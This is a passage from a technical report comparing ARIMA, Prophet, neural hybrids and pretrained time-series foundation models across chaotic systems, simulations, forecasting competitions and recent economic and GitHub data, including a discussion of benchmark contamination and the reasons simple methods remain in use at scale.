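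The table shows the average number of Lyapunov times each method stayed accurate across the 135 systems, for almost clean data and for data with noise equal to 10% of the series' standard deviation.

| Method | 0.1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Parroting | 2.17 | 1.04 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Parroting performed best at both noise levels, but 10% noise cut its lead over TimesFM from about 1.1 Lyapunov times to 0.15. Zhang and Gilpin also ran AutoARIMA and report that parroting outperformed all the baselines, especially with longer histories. With short histories, Chronos did better than parroting, partly because it can continue a local trend.

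The method also worked on real measurements. On electrocardiograms, its mean absolute error over 50 steps was 0.62, against 0.68 for the best pretrained model, Moirai. On a network of electronic circuits, its error was 0.08, against 0.11 for Chronos. Parroting relies on the series returning to the same states, so it would do badly on sales with a steady upward trend unless the forecaster removed the trend first.

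A longer history improves the forecast by making a close match more likely, but each further improvement takes much more data. Zhang and Gilpin show that the distance to the best match is proportional to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the history and d is the fractal dimension of the system, a measure of how much space its path fills. With d = 2, halving the initial error takes four times as much data. Extending the forecast by one Lyapunov time requires an initial error 2.7 times smaller, which takes about 7.4 times as much data.

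### Pretraining on chaos

If ordinary pretrained models only copy, a model trained on chaotic systems might learn something better. For *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) generated about 20,000 chaotic systems by altering and combining 129 known ones, and trained a 21-million-parameter Transformer on them. They tested it on 9,300 systems derived from originals they had kept out of training. Panda had lower errors than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and a version of Chronos they had trained further on the same chaotic data. It also beat that version on recordings of a double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits.

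With the total amount of training data held constant, Panda's accuracy on new systems improved when it was trained on more systems with fewer examples of each. But its forecasts drift towards the mean at long horizons. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (May 2026) reports the same problem on a simulated food chain, where Panda predicted several cycles accurately but could not reproduce the long-term behaviour.

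The drift towards the mean is correct for a point forecast scored by squared error, as the logistic map shows, although researchers in this field usually call it a failure. It is a failure if the user needs a realistic path, for example to estimate how often a river will flood. ARIMA point forecasts have the same limitation, but simulated ARIMA paths keep fluctuating.

The training objective contributes to the problem. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies a very small model in which one parameter determines whether forecasts settle into a repeating cycle or remain chaotic. Minimising one-step squared error put the parameter on the wrong side of the boundary between the two regimes, while training for long-run behaviour put it on the right side.

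*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, released in October, that generates complete possible futures instead of a separate range for each step. It forecast chaotic systems more accurately than Panda at short range, and its long forecasts kept fluctuating realistically, while those of strong competitors soon flattened out. It also ranked second on fev-bench, so it could follow chaotic dynamics without losing accuracy on ordinary series.

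### Adding a neural network to ARIMA

A hybrid tries to keep ARIMA's strengths and repair its main weakness. The best-known version comes from G. Peter Zhang's 2003 paper, *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*. It assumes that a series is the sum of a linear part L and a nonlinear part N:

$$y_t=L_t+N_t$$

The forecaster first fits an ARIMA model and calculates its residuals, e. Any linear pattern should now be gone, so whatever structure remains must be nonlinear. The next step is to train a small neural network to predict each residual from the previous n residuals:

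$$\hat N_t=f(e_{t-1},e_{t-2},\dots,e_{t-n})$$

The final forecast is the sum of the two predictions. If ARIMA forecasts 126 and the network predicts a residual of −4, the hybrid forecast is 122.

Zhang tested one-step forecasts on three well-known series: yearly sunspot numbers, yearly counts of lynx trapped in Canada, and the weekly pound-dollar exchange rate. The table gives mean squared errors over the full test periods.

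| Series | Test points | ARIMA | Neural network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | 67 | 306 | 351 | 280 |
| Lynx (logarithms) | 14 | 0.0205 | 0.0205 | 0.0172 |
| Pound/dollar (× 10⁻⁵) | 52 | 4.53 | 4.53 | 4.36 |

The hybrid had the lowest error on all three series. Its error was 8% lower than ARIMA's on sunspots, 16% lower on lynx and 4% lower on the exchange rate. These are modest gains on small test sets, and 14 lynx counts are too few to establish much. The results also don't show how the hybrid would perform at longer horizons.

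In 2005, Tugba Taskaya-Temizel and Matthew Casey showed on nine datasets that combinations of a linear autoregression and a neural network do not necessarily beat their components, and can do significantly worse. They objected in particular to the assumption that the first model's residuals are a suitable input for the second.

That assumption can fail for the threshold series, whose next value depends on whether the current value is above 100. A residual of 5 can occur at 90 or at 110, so a network that receives only residuals may be unable to determine which rule applies. Some later hybrids solve this by also giving the network the past values. Others train both parts together so that the first does not remove information the second needs. One of these, the winner of the M4 forecasting competition, used exponential smoothing instead of ARIMA.

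## ARIMA against pretrained forecasters on series they have not seen

A test of a pretrained forecaster is fair only if the model was not trained on the test data. Researchers cannot be sure of this with public benchmarks, so they have turned to simulated series and data recorded after the models were trained. In one large simulation and on recent US economic data, AutoARIMA was about as accurate as the best pretrained models. On recent activity from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it was much less accurate than they were. Only the GitHub test included Prophet, which did worse than AutoARIMA.

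### How test data get into training data

A fair test of ARIMA or Prophet only requires hiding the future of the series being forecast. A pretrained forecaster may have already trained on that future, because its training data often come from the same public archives as the benchmarks. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through the publications on 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never been in any model's training data. For example, one collection of Australian electricity demand served as training data for Lag-Llama and Timer, and as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM.

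Such overlaps are hard to find because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. One set of electricity records appears under three names in different collections. A popular solar power dataset exists in versions with 5-minute, 10-minute, hourly, daily and weekly readings.

A model can also benefit from training on related series that cover the test period, even if it has never seen the test series. Stock markets around the world crashed together in early 2020, so a model trained on the German index through that year has learned roughly how the American one moved. Meyer and colleagues showed this with a small Transformer that never trained on the S&P 500. Its mean absolute error on the S&P 500 during the crash was 190 points when its training data included seven other stock indices up to December 2020, and 217 points when the data for those indices ended in December 2019. From May 2020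 onwards, the two versions did equally well.

### How much contamination helps

Estimates of how much training on test data improves a model's accuracy vary widely. Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai without any GIFT-Eval test data and compared it with the original version, whose training data had included 0.1% of that test data. Meyer and colleagues calculated that the original's MAPE was 8 percentage points lower on short tasks, 15 on medium ones and 29 on long ones. The largest version of the model gained the most.

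These averages are not very reliable. A single pair of results, a MAPE of 49% with contamination and 169% without, accounts for 10 of the 29 points in the gap. Twelve of the 72 underlying figures exactly repeat figures for another dataset, which looks like a copying error. The training data for the two versions of Moirai also differed in other ways, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

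Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect on daily rainfall. They confirmed, value by value, that 299 stretches of rain-gauge records were in Chronos's training files, and compared them with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not. Chronos did slightly worse on the stretches it had trained on, but those were also harder to forecast. After adjusting for that difference, they concluded with 97.5% confidence that the advantage from training was no more than 5.7% of the model's loss.

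Yang and colleagues then planted copies of series in the training data of six models and continued the training. Five of the models needed between 8 and 80 repetitions before they forecast a copied series noticeably better, and a small version of Moirai showed no effect after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original training used each day of the rain records only about once, which would explain why it gained so little. The rainfall result covers only one family of models and one kind of data, and a model that saw its training data many times could gain more.

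The benchmark fev-bench relies on developers to report which of its datasets they trained on. Shchur and colleagues argue that public benchmarks have no practical alternative, because nobody can yet detect contamination reliably. They do not count it as contamination if a model trained on the same data at a different frequency, such as daily totals of an hourly test series. Meyer and colleagues think this should count, since both versions contain the same trends and shocks.

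Fev-bench also assigns the seasonal naive score to any method that crashes or runs out of time on a task. ARIMA is slow with long seasonal periods, so some of AutoARIMA's reported results could be seasonal naive scores. TimesFM-3's first place on fev-bench is good evidence about public datasets, but weaker evidence about a company's private sales records.

### A simulation with known answers

Simulated series avoid contamination because they don't exist until the researcher generates them. The researcher also knows the process that produced them. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that a study of real data, such as a recent comparison of six pretrained models with seasonal ARIMA on Hong Kong influenza records, cannot show why a model does well.

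For their own simulation, they generated 200 series for each of the 36 combinations of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), or 7,200 series in total. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. The statistical methods received the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the observations. The table shows average MASE for the shortest and longest series.

| Process | AutoARIMA, 24 obs. | TimesFM-3, 24 obs. | AutoARIMA, 200 obs. | TimesFM-3, 200 obs. |
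|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with one lag | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| The same with a moving-average term | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 5.28 | 4.66 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 1.57 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Level that jumps once | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Logistic growth | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
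| Intermittent demand | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| One lag, with noise of changing size | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than AutoARIMA in 11 of the 36 combinations and significantly less accurate in 9. The other 16 showed no significant difference, but the test would often miss differences below about 6%.

Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, lengths, main methods and these significance tests in a written protocol before they made any forecasts. The protocol included five predictions, and none fully held. They expected the statistical methods to have their largest advantage on short series from processes those methods can represent exactly, but on the 24-observation series TimesFM-3 usually did better. They added the worst-case ratios, the other pretrained models, the 48-step forecasts and most of the tests on real data after seeing the first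 results, so those parts are exploratory.

### Seasonal series and the worst case

On the seasonal ARIMA series with at least four yearly cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. These series come from AutoARIMA's own family of models, so they are the most favourable test for it. AutoARIMA's error was also 4 to 12% lower on the seasonal exponential smoothing series. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year did not close the gap and raised its error in seven of the eight seasonal combinations.

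With only two cycles of data, AutoARIMA's rules for short series limited it to non-seasonal models, and TimesFM-3's error on the seasonal ARIMA series was 42% lower than AutoARIMA's. The seasonal naive rule had a lower error still, at 1.03 against TimesFM-3's 1.32, so an ARIMA model with its seasonal difference set by hand would probably have beaten TimesFM-3 too.

Ebrahim and colleagues measure how badly each method can fail. They divide its error in each combination by the best method's error in that combination, and report the largest ratio.

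| Method | Worst ratio to the best method |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2.18 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.22 |
| TiRex | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.75 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.06 |
| AutoETS | 3.50 |
| Theta | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was unusually dependable, but the other four pretrained models were no more dependable than AutoARIMA. AutoARIMA was also close to the best method in the typical combination, with a median ratio of 1.03, compared with 1.01 for TimesFM-3.

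AutoARIMA's worst ratio, 2.22, comes from the 24-month seasonal ARIMA series, where the seasonal naive rule with the correct period of 12 did best. Excluding the two-cycle series lowers AutoARIMA's worst ratio to 1.62 and leaves TimesFM-3's at 1.31.

The ratio also depends on whether the user knows the seasonal period. In a second version of the simulation, with randomly varied parameters, the statistical methods had to detect seasonality with a test that needs at least three cycles. The 24-month series were too short for this test, so the seasonal naive rule could not use the seasonal period and its error rose from 1.09 to 4.26. AutoARIMA's error stayed at 2.30, but its ratio fell to 1.58 because the best method was now TimesFM-3, with an error of 1.45. TimesFM-3's own worst ratio in this version was 1.55, close to AutoARIMA's.

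The first comparison is more relevant to monthly sales, because the period is known to be 12. The second is more relevant to data with an unknown cycle, such as readings from an unfamiliar machine.

### Jumps, ceilings and zeros

On series whose level jumped, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than AutoARIMA's with 48 observations and 6% lower with 96. At the other lengths, their errors were nearly equal. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals were about half as wide as those of the statistical methods but covered 83 to 89% of outcomes.

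Logistic growth produced larger differences. TimesFM-3's error was 30% lower than AutoARIMA's with 48 observations and 28% lower with 96, but AutoARIMA was 5% better with 24. Growth levels off during the forecast period, so a model that extends a recent slope overshoots. Prophet's logistic trend has the same shape as these series and should do well if the user supplies the right capacity and floor, but the simulation did not include it.

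As noted earlier, TimesFM-3's lower MASE on intermittent demand mostly reflects its near-zero median forecast. When Ebrahim and colleagues used the average of its nine predicted deciles instead, it was about as accurate as AutoARIMA on squared error. TimesFM-3 predicted the whole distribution better, with a score about 15% lower, because AutoARIMA's normal intervals assign some probability to negative sales. But the deciles of the past observations scored slightly better than both models at every length. A shop with this kind of demand could therefore use its own sales history as the predicted distribution instead of either model.

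### Forecasts four years ahead

Ebrahim and colleagues generated the same processes again with a horizon of 48 steps, or four years of monthly data. The table gives the worst ratios, excluding the logistic series.

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13 to 24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25 to 48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

Beyond two years, AutoARIMA had a smaller worst case than TimesFM-3. In the median combination, TimesFM-3 still did slightly better, with 1.06 times the best method's error compared with 1.09 for AutoARIMA.

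The longest logistic series had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began, and they stayed there. All three pretrained models tested at this horizon predicted a decline. By step 48, Chronos-2's average forecast had fallen to 146, TimesFM-3's to 128 and TimesFM-2.5's to 98. Over the 48 steps, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value.

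The simulation cannot establish the cause, but it may be a pull towards the historical average. These series spent most of their history near 20, so their average is only about 66. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues measured such a pull in other pretrained models in *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026). Their benchmark, SimpleTimeBench, contains 28 simple processes, each with 208 observations of history and a 48-step forecast. On trends and cycles, an unbiased forecast should err towards the historical average half the time. Chronos-2 did so 69% of the time, Toto 66% and Moirai 80%.

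### Exponential growth and leading indicators

SimpleTimeBench did not include ARIMA or Prophet, but older methods can easily solve some of its tasks. Chronos-2 continued straight lines almost perfectly, but on exponential growth its error was 37% of the error from repeating the last value. A random walk with drift, fitted to the logarithms, would continue the exponential curve exactly if the growth rate is constant.

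The pretrained models also made little use of leading indicators. In one task, they received a second series that showed the target's values 48 steps early, so they could have copied the whole forecast from it. On random walks, the second series reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues found the same weakness on the Delaware River, where changes in flow at one gauge reach another, 100 miles away, about 14 hours later. Adding data from the first gauge reduced MASE from 8.82 to 6.69 for DLinear, the small linear model from the long-horizon tests, but only from 7.16 to 6.74 for Chronos-2.

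A user who knows the delay can probably work around this. Chronos-2 does use extra inputs when given their future values, so the user could shift the leading gauge's readings forward by 14 hours and supply them as known values. A regression with ARIMA errors can use the shifted readings in the same way.

### Monthly business and economic data

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, and results on them may not carry over. Ebrahim and colleagues matched each of 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition to the most similar simulated series, and found that the matches barely predicted whether TimesFM-3 or AutoARIMA would be more accurate on the real series.

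One test on these M4 series was planned in advance. For 18-month forecasts made from up to three dates per series, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.914 and AutoARIMA had 0.923. An average of the Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA forecasts scored 0.907. None of these differences was statistically detectable.

A later analysis of the official test period shortened the history available to each method. The table shows average MASE.

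| History used | AutoARIMA | Average of three statistical methods | TimesFM-3 | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 24 months | 1.175 | 1.096 | 1.046 | 1.027 |
| Last 48 months | 1.019 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Last 96 months | 0.979 | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Full history | 0.939 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.916 |

As in the simulation, pretrained models helped most when the history was short. With four years of data, averaging three statistical forecasts worked as well as the pretrained models. Four of the original M4 entries from 2018 beat every pretrained model on the competition's score. M4 has been public for years, so the pretrained models may have benefited from seeing it in training, although Google's documentation suggests that TimesFM-3 did not train on these series.

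More recent data reduce that risk. Ebrahim and colleagues gave each method 240 months of data, ending in December 2024, from each of 101 US macroeconomic series and scored its forecasts for January 2025 to June 2026.

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 |

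AutoARIMA had the lowest mean error, but its lead over TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's mean error, including short-term interest rates, which it predicted would keep falling much further than they did after the 2024 cuts. All the series cover the same 18 months and many move together, so they provide much less evidence than 101 independent tests would.

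Google released TimesFM-3 after this test period had ended, so the model could have been trained on the test data, although Google's documentation lists no real training data later than November 2023. Such contamination could only have helped TimesFM-3, so it cannot explain AutoARIMA's lead.

Newer data can also be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to training. Yang and colleagues found that Chronos predicted rainfall from 2024 onwards better than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, even at gauges it had never trained on. Comparing a model's scores on old and new data is therefore not enough to measure contamination. Comparing two methods on the same new data avoids this problem.

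Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) are more favourable to pretrained models in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*. They tested Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT on New Zealand's economic growth from 1999 to 2024, against ARIMA, a forecast that repeats the last value, and two models from the country's central bank. They conclude that the pretrained models can match or beat the classical ones, and recover their accuracy faster after a shock.

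This is weak evidence about unseen series. The study uses four related series of 101 quarters each, and most of those quarters predate the models. The models could have learned the shape of the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic from other countries' data, which would also make them appear to recover faster.

### A live test that includes Prophet

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which every method must forecast before the outcome exists. The methods forecast counts of events in 400 popular GitHub projects, such as new bug reports, code changes and stars, which users give to projects they like. Forecasts reach between 1 and 24 steps ahead, depending on whether the counts are hourly, daily, weekly or monthly. The table shows results up to 12 February 2026. Ranks are averages among 11 methods, and 1 is best.

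| Method | Median MASE, relative to an all-zero forecast | Rank on MASE | Rank on CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.61 | 2.98 | 2.04 |
| TiRex | 0.76 | 2.94 | 4.22 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.79 | 3.03 | 4.17 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.79 | 3.34 | 4.35 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.27 | 5.39 | 9.50 |
| AutoARIMA | 3.16 | 7.84 | 5.84 |
| Prophet | 4.26 | 9.79 | 8.64 |

The pretrained models ranked well ahead of AutoARIMA and Prophet on both measures. On MASE, only the historical average ranked below Prophet.

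The size of the gap in MASE should be treated with some caution. AutoARIMA's median error was three times that of an all-zero forecast, so many of the counts are probably zero or close to it. Forecasts near zero then score well on MASE, as they do for intermittent demand. On CRPS, AutoARIMA's median was 2.26 times that of the all-zero forecast, about the same as TiRex (2.27) and Chronos-2 (2.34), and only TimesFM-2.5 did much better, at 1.06.

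Garza and colleagues call these results an early snapshot, and the hourly test had started only four days before the cutoff. Still, Prophet's low rank is unsurprising, because Prophet fits a curve to the calendar and cannot follow the bursts in GitHub activity. The forecasts covered at most 24 steps, so the test provides no evidence about Prophet at long horizons.

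## Why simple methods remain in use for thousands of series

A supermarket chain with 50 shops and 10,000 products has half a million sales series, too many to study individually. Many such firms use exponential smoothing, ARIMA or Prophet, although pretrained forecasters now match or beat these methods on many tests. Short histories and the need to explain and correct forecasts are still good reasons to keep a model simple. Saving computation is a good reason to use the very simplest methods, but no longer a reason to use AutoARIMA.

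### What "at scale" meant at Facebook

The "scale" in Taylor and Letham's "Forecasting at Scale" refers to three difficulties other than computing power. Many people had to make forecasts, often without training in time series. The series were of many kinds, each with its own oddities. And once the software had produced hundreds or thousands of forecasts, someone had to find the bad ones. Taylor and Letham found computation and storage fairly easy, because many machines can fit separate series at the same time.

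Nixtla compared AutoARIMA and Prophet on speed and accuracy and concluded that Prophet is "definitely not a model for forecasting time series at scale". Prophet may still help a hundred product managers make passable forecasts, even if it is a poor choice for generating a million forecasts automatically. Nixtla attributes Prophet's popularity mainly to its ease of use.

To find the bad forecasts, Taylor and Letham propose a loop:

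1. An analyst sets up a model.
2. Software makes forecasts from several past dates, using both that model and simple baselines such as the last value or the average.
3. The software compares the forecasts with what happened and flags the suspicious ones, most urgent first.
4. The analyst looks at the flagged forecasts, adjusts the model, and the loop starts again.

They give three rules for flagging.

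| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's errors are large compared with the baselines' | The model has the wrong form | Change the trend or the seasonality |
| Every method has a large error on the same date | An outlier | Delete that observation |
| Errors rise sharply from one forecast date to the next | The series now behaves differently | Add a changepoint, or model the two periods separately |

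Suppose one product's forecasts from four successive dates have average errors of 8%, 9%, 8% and 21%. A rule that flags sharp increases in error would flag this product. The analyst might remember that the shop raised the price just before the fourth date, and add a changepoint at the time of the price rise.

Prophet's software covers the second step and part of the third. According to the manual by Duong and colleagues, its cross-validation function by default starts a new forecast every half horizon, once the history is three horizons long. With three years of daily data and a 90-day horizon, each series is fitted 17 times, once per forecast date. Users have to write the flagging rules themselves.

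The steps up to flagging work with any forecasting method, and only the adjustment depends on the model. A product manager can enter the date of a price rise but is unlikely to know whether `auto.arima` needs another moving-average term. This is a good argument for models that non-specialists can adjust, but not for Prophet alone, since a regression with ARIMA errors can include the same price change.

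The large comparisons earlier in this report ran Prophet automatically. They are good evidence against using it unattended on thousands of series, but they did not test it with an analyst involved, which is how Taylor and Letham meant it to be used.

### Few observations, few parameters

Short series favour simple models because every coefficient has to be estimated, and every estimate contains some error. For a regression with k coefficients and n observations, where k is much smaller than n, the expected squared error of a forecast is roughly

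$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)+\text{bias}^2$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the last term, the bias, is the error from leaving part of the real pattern out of the model. With 50 observations, each extra coefficient adds 2% of the noise variance to the error, so it is worth including only if it reduces the bias term by more than that.

Suppose a product's monthly sales have noise with a variance of 100 and a seasonal pattern with a variance of 30. One pair of sine and cosine waves can account for 24 of that 30. The table gives the expected squared error of three models.

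| Model | Coefficients | 50 months | 500 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average for the whole year | 1 | 132 | 130 |
| An average and one pair of waves | 3 | 112 | 107 |
| A separate average for each month | 12 | 124 | 102 |

With 50 months of data, the pair of waves does best. The twelve monthly averages capture the whole seasonal pattern, which removes 6 in bias but adds 18 in estimation error. With 500 months, the monthly averages do best. The model without seasonality does worst in both cases, so a model can also be too simple.

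This reasoning explains an influential 2018 result. Spyros Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos compared statistical and machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. The statistical methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, were consistently more accurate. Most of the machine-learning methods, including several neural networks, did not beat a seasonal naive forecast.

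Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, suspected that the series were too short, with 118 observations on average and at most 144. So they took 90 series of at least 1,000 observations from several fields and cut each to 1,000. They trained ten methods on the first 18 observations of each series and forecast the 19th, then trained on 19 and forecast the 20th, and so on to the end. Five of the methods were statistical, including `auto.arima`, Theta and TBATS, and five were learned, including random forests (averages of many decision trees) and Gaussian processes.

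The statistical methods ranked better when the training data were short, and the learned methods ranked better as the data grew. Every series appears at every length, so the design can separate the effect of length from the effect of the type of data, which the 2018 study could not do.

Cerqueira and colleagues compared methods by rank, which shows how often a method won but not by how much. One of their learned methods was a penalised linear regression, so the advantage of learning doesn't depend entirely on nonlinearity. They also fitted each learned model to a single series and left out the kinds of neural network that most later studies use.

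For a business, the number of observations depends mostly on how often it records them. A thousand monthly figures would take 83 years to collect, and a thousand daily figures less than three. The case for very small models is therefore strong for monthly sales and weak for daily or hourly data. In GIFT-Eval, AutoARIMA likewise did well on monthly series and poorly on hourly ones.

### One model for many series

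The argument about short histories assumes that every series gets its own model. A firm with 1,000 products and 50 months of sales has 50,000 observations, enough to train a much larger model shared across the products.

Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman work out what sharing gains in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*. They start from a standard result in machine learning. Suppose a method picks one forecasting function from a set of |𝓗| candidates, using N independent observations, and that errors lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

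$$E_{\text{new}}<E_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The square root limits how much worse the method can do on new data than on its training data.

For K series with T observations each, N = KT. A local method picks a separate function for each series, so it has |𝓗|ᴷ possible combinations, and the logarithm of that number is K log|𝓗|. The limit depends on this logarithm divided by N, so K cancels and adding more series hardly tightens the limit. A global method picks one function for all the series, so its limit tightens as series are added. With 1,000 series, the logarithm for the global method can be about 1,000 times as large as for one local model before its limit becomes looser than the local method's.

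By coefficient count, too, ARIMA models that are simple individually can be more complex together than one model shared by all the series. A thousand ARIMA models with three coefficients each have 3,000 coefficients in total, while a single regression on the last 50 values, shared by all 1,000 series, has 51 including the constant.

The limit is only a rough guide. Sales on neighbouring days and in neighbouring shops are not independent, so 50,000 observations contain less information than the 50,000 independent ones used in the formula. The formula also does not show how large the training error is, so a global model that fits badly can stay well within the limit and still forecast badly.

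A global model also needs a longer memory. Suppose two products both sold 50 units in March, and one peaks in July while the other peaks in December. A shared model that uses only the latest value must give both the same forecast for April. If it uses the last twelve months, it can tell them apart. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's proof that a global method can reproduce any set of local forecasts relies on letting the global function use the whole history.

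To test the theory, Montero-Manso and Hyndman used crude global methods, such as linear regressions, polynomials and plain neural networks, without seasonal terms or tuning. These methods performed well on a range of benchmark datasets. The global linear models were competitive with local methods that had about a thousand times as many parameters in total, even on collections of series with no obvious connection.

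This weakens the case for giving every series its own ARIMA model. A firm that wants a simple method for thousands of series could seriously consider fitting one linear regression to all of them. The linear layer that beat the early Transformers works this way, using one set of weights for all 321 electricity customers.

### The M4 and M5 competitions

Makridakis has organised forecasting competitions since the 1980s. The fourth, M4, took place in 2018 and used 100,000 series, most of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. It scored forecasts by OWA, which is 1 for a naive forecast with seasonal adjustment. Lower scores are better.

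None of the six purely machine-learning entries beat Comb, a benchmark that averages three kinds of exponential smoothing, and only one beat the adjusted naive forecast. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical models. The winner, ES-RNN, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and scored 0.821, compared with 0.898 for Comb and 0.903 for ARIMA.

Pure machine learning can work on business series, although the poor results of the six M4 entries that used it briefly led many people to conclude otherwise. In 2019 the N-BEATS paper reported a score of 0.795 on the same data for a neural network trained on many series at once.

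The fifth competition, M5, ran in 2020 on daily sales at Walmart. Teams had to forecast 28 days for 30,490 combinations of product and shop, along with totals by department, shop and state, for a total of 42,840 series. They had about five years of daily history, plus prices and a calendar of events. Having thousands of related series with that much history and useful outside information is close to ideal for a global model.

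The winning entry in the M5 competition used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Its average error was about 22% lower than that of the best benchmark, exponential smoothing. The winner trained 220 models, each on data from a single shop or from one product category or department within a shop. Half the models were iterated and half direct, and each final forecast averaged the forecasts of six models. Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe grouping series in this way as a compromise between one model for everything and one model per series.

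The winner's error on Walmart's total sales was less than half that of exponential smoothing, but on single products in single shops it was only about 3% lower. The improvement would therefore have helped a retailer that plans warehouses and staff from total sales much more than one that forecasts mainly to restock shelves.

Of the 5,507 teams, only 7.5% beat exponential smoothing, a method from the 1950s, even though boosted trees were freely available to all of them. This is partly because an open online contest attracts beginners and people who lose interest after one attempt. But a firm with one part-time analyst is probably more like the typical team than the winner.

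### How ES-RNN and FFORMA work

Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, designed ES-RNN to combine local and global parts. Every series has its own level l and seasonal factors s, which exponential smoothing updates after each observation:

$$l_t=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+m}=\gamma\,\frac{y_t}{l_t}+(1-\gamma)\,s_t$$

The smoothing weights α and γ also belong to the individual series. Dividing the data by the level and the seasonal factor puts all series on a common scale. One recurrent neural network, shared by many series, then takes a window of the scaled values and predicts a correction r for each future step. The forecast is

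$$\hat y_{T+h}=l_T\;s_{T+h}\;e^{\,r_h}$$

If a product's level is 100, its July factor is 1.4 and the network's correction is 0.03, the July forecast is 100 × 1.4 × e^0.03, or about 144. The seasonal pattern comes from the product's own series, while the network can learn from all the series how growth tends to continue or fade.

Training adjusts the smoothing weights, the starting seasonal factors and the network together. Zhang's 2003 hybrid instead fitted ARIMA first, then trained the network on the residuals.

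FFORMA, which came second in M4, adds no forecasting model of its own. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and Talagala built it to decide how much to trust each of nine existing methods. AutoARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, the naive rules and a simple neural network are among them. For training, the software hides the end of each series, runs the nine methods and records their errors. It also measures 42 features of the series, such as its length and the strength of its trend and seasonality. Boosted trees then learn to turn the features f into weights w that make the weighted error small:

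$$\min_w\;\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j(f_i)\,L_{ij}$$

where L is the error of method j on series i, and the weights for each series add up to 1. Suppose a new series gets weights of 0.5 for AutoARIMA, 0.3 for Theta and 0.2 for the seasonal naive rule, and their forecasts are 120, 110 and 130. The combined forecast is 60 + 33 + 26 = 119.

FFORMA and ES-RNN still compare well with newer methods. When Ebrahim and colleagues rescored the original M4 forecasts on 1,000 monthly series, FFORMA had an OWA of 0.831 and ES-RNN 0.848 (lower is better). TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter network, scored 0.862, a plain average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA scored 0.868, and AutoARIMA alone scored 0.891. Differences of a few hundredths could be due to the choice of series. Still, the plain average came within 1% of TimesFM-3, and anyone who already runs AutoARIMA can add the other two methods with very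 little extra computing time.

### Running times

People often defend simple methods because they run quickly. Ebrahim and colleagues timed several methods on the same 200 seasonal series of 96 observations each. The last column shows their times scaled up to a million series.

| Method | Hardware | Time per series | Time for a million series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | One core | 2.8 ms | 0.8 hours |
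| Theta | One core | 9.1 ms | 2.5 hours |
| AutoETS | One core | 107 ms | 30 hours |
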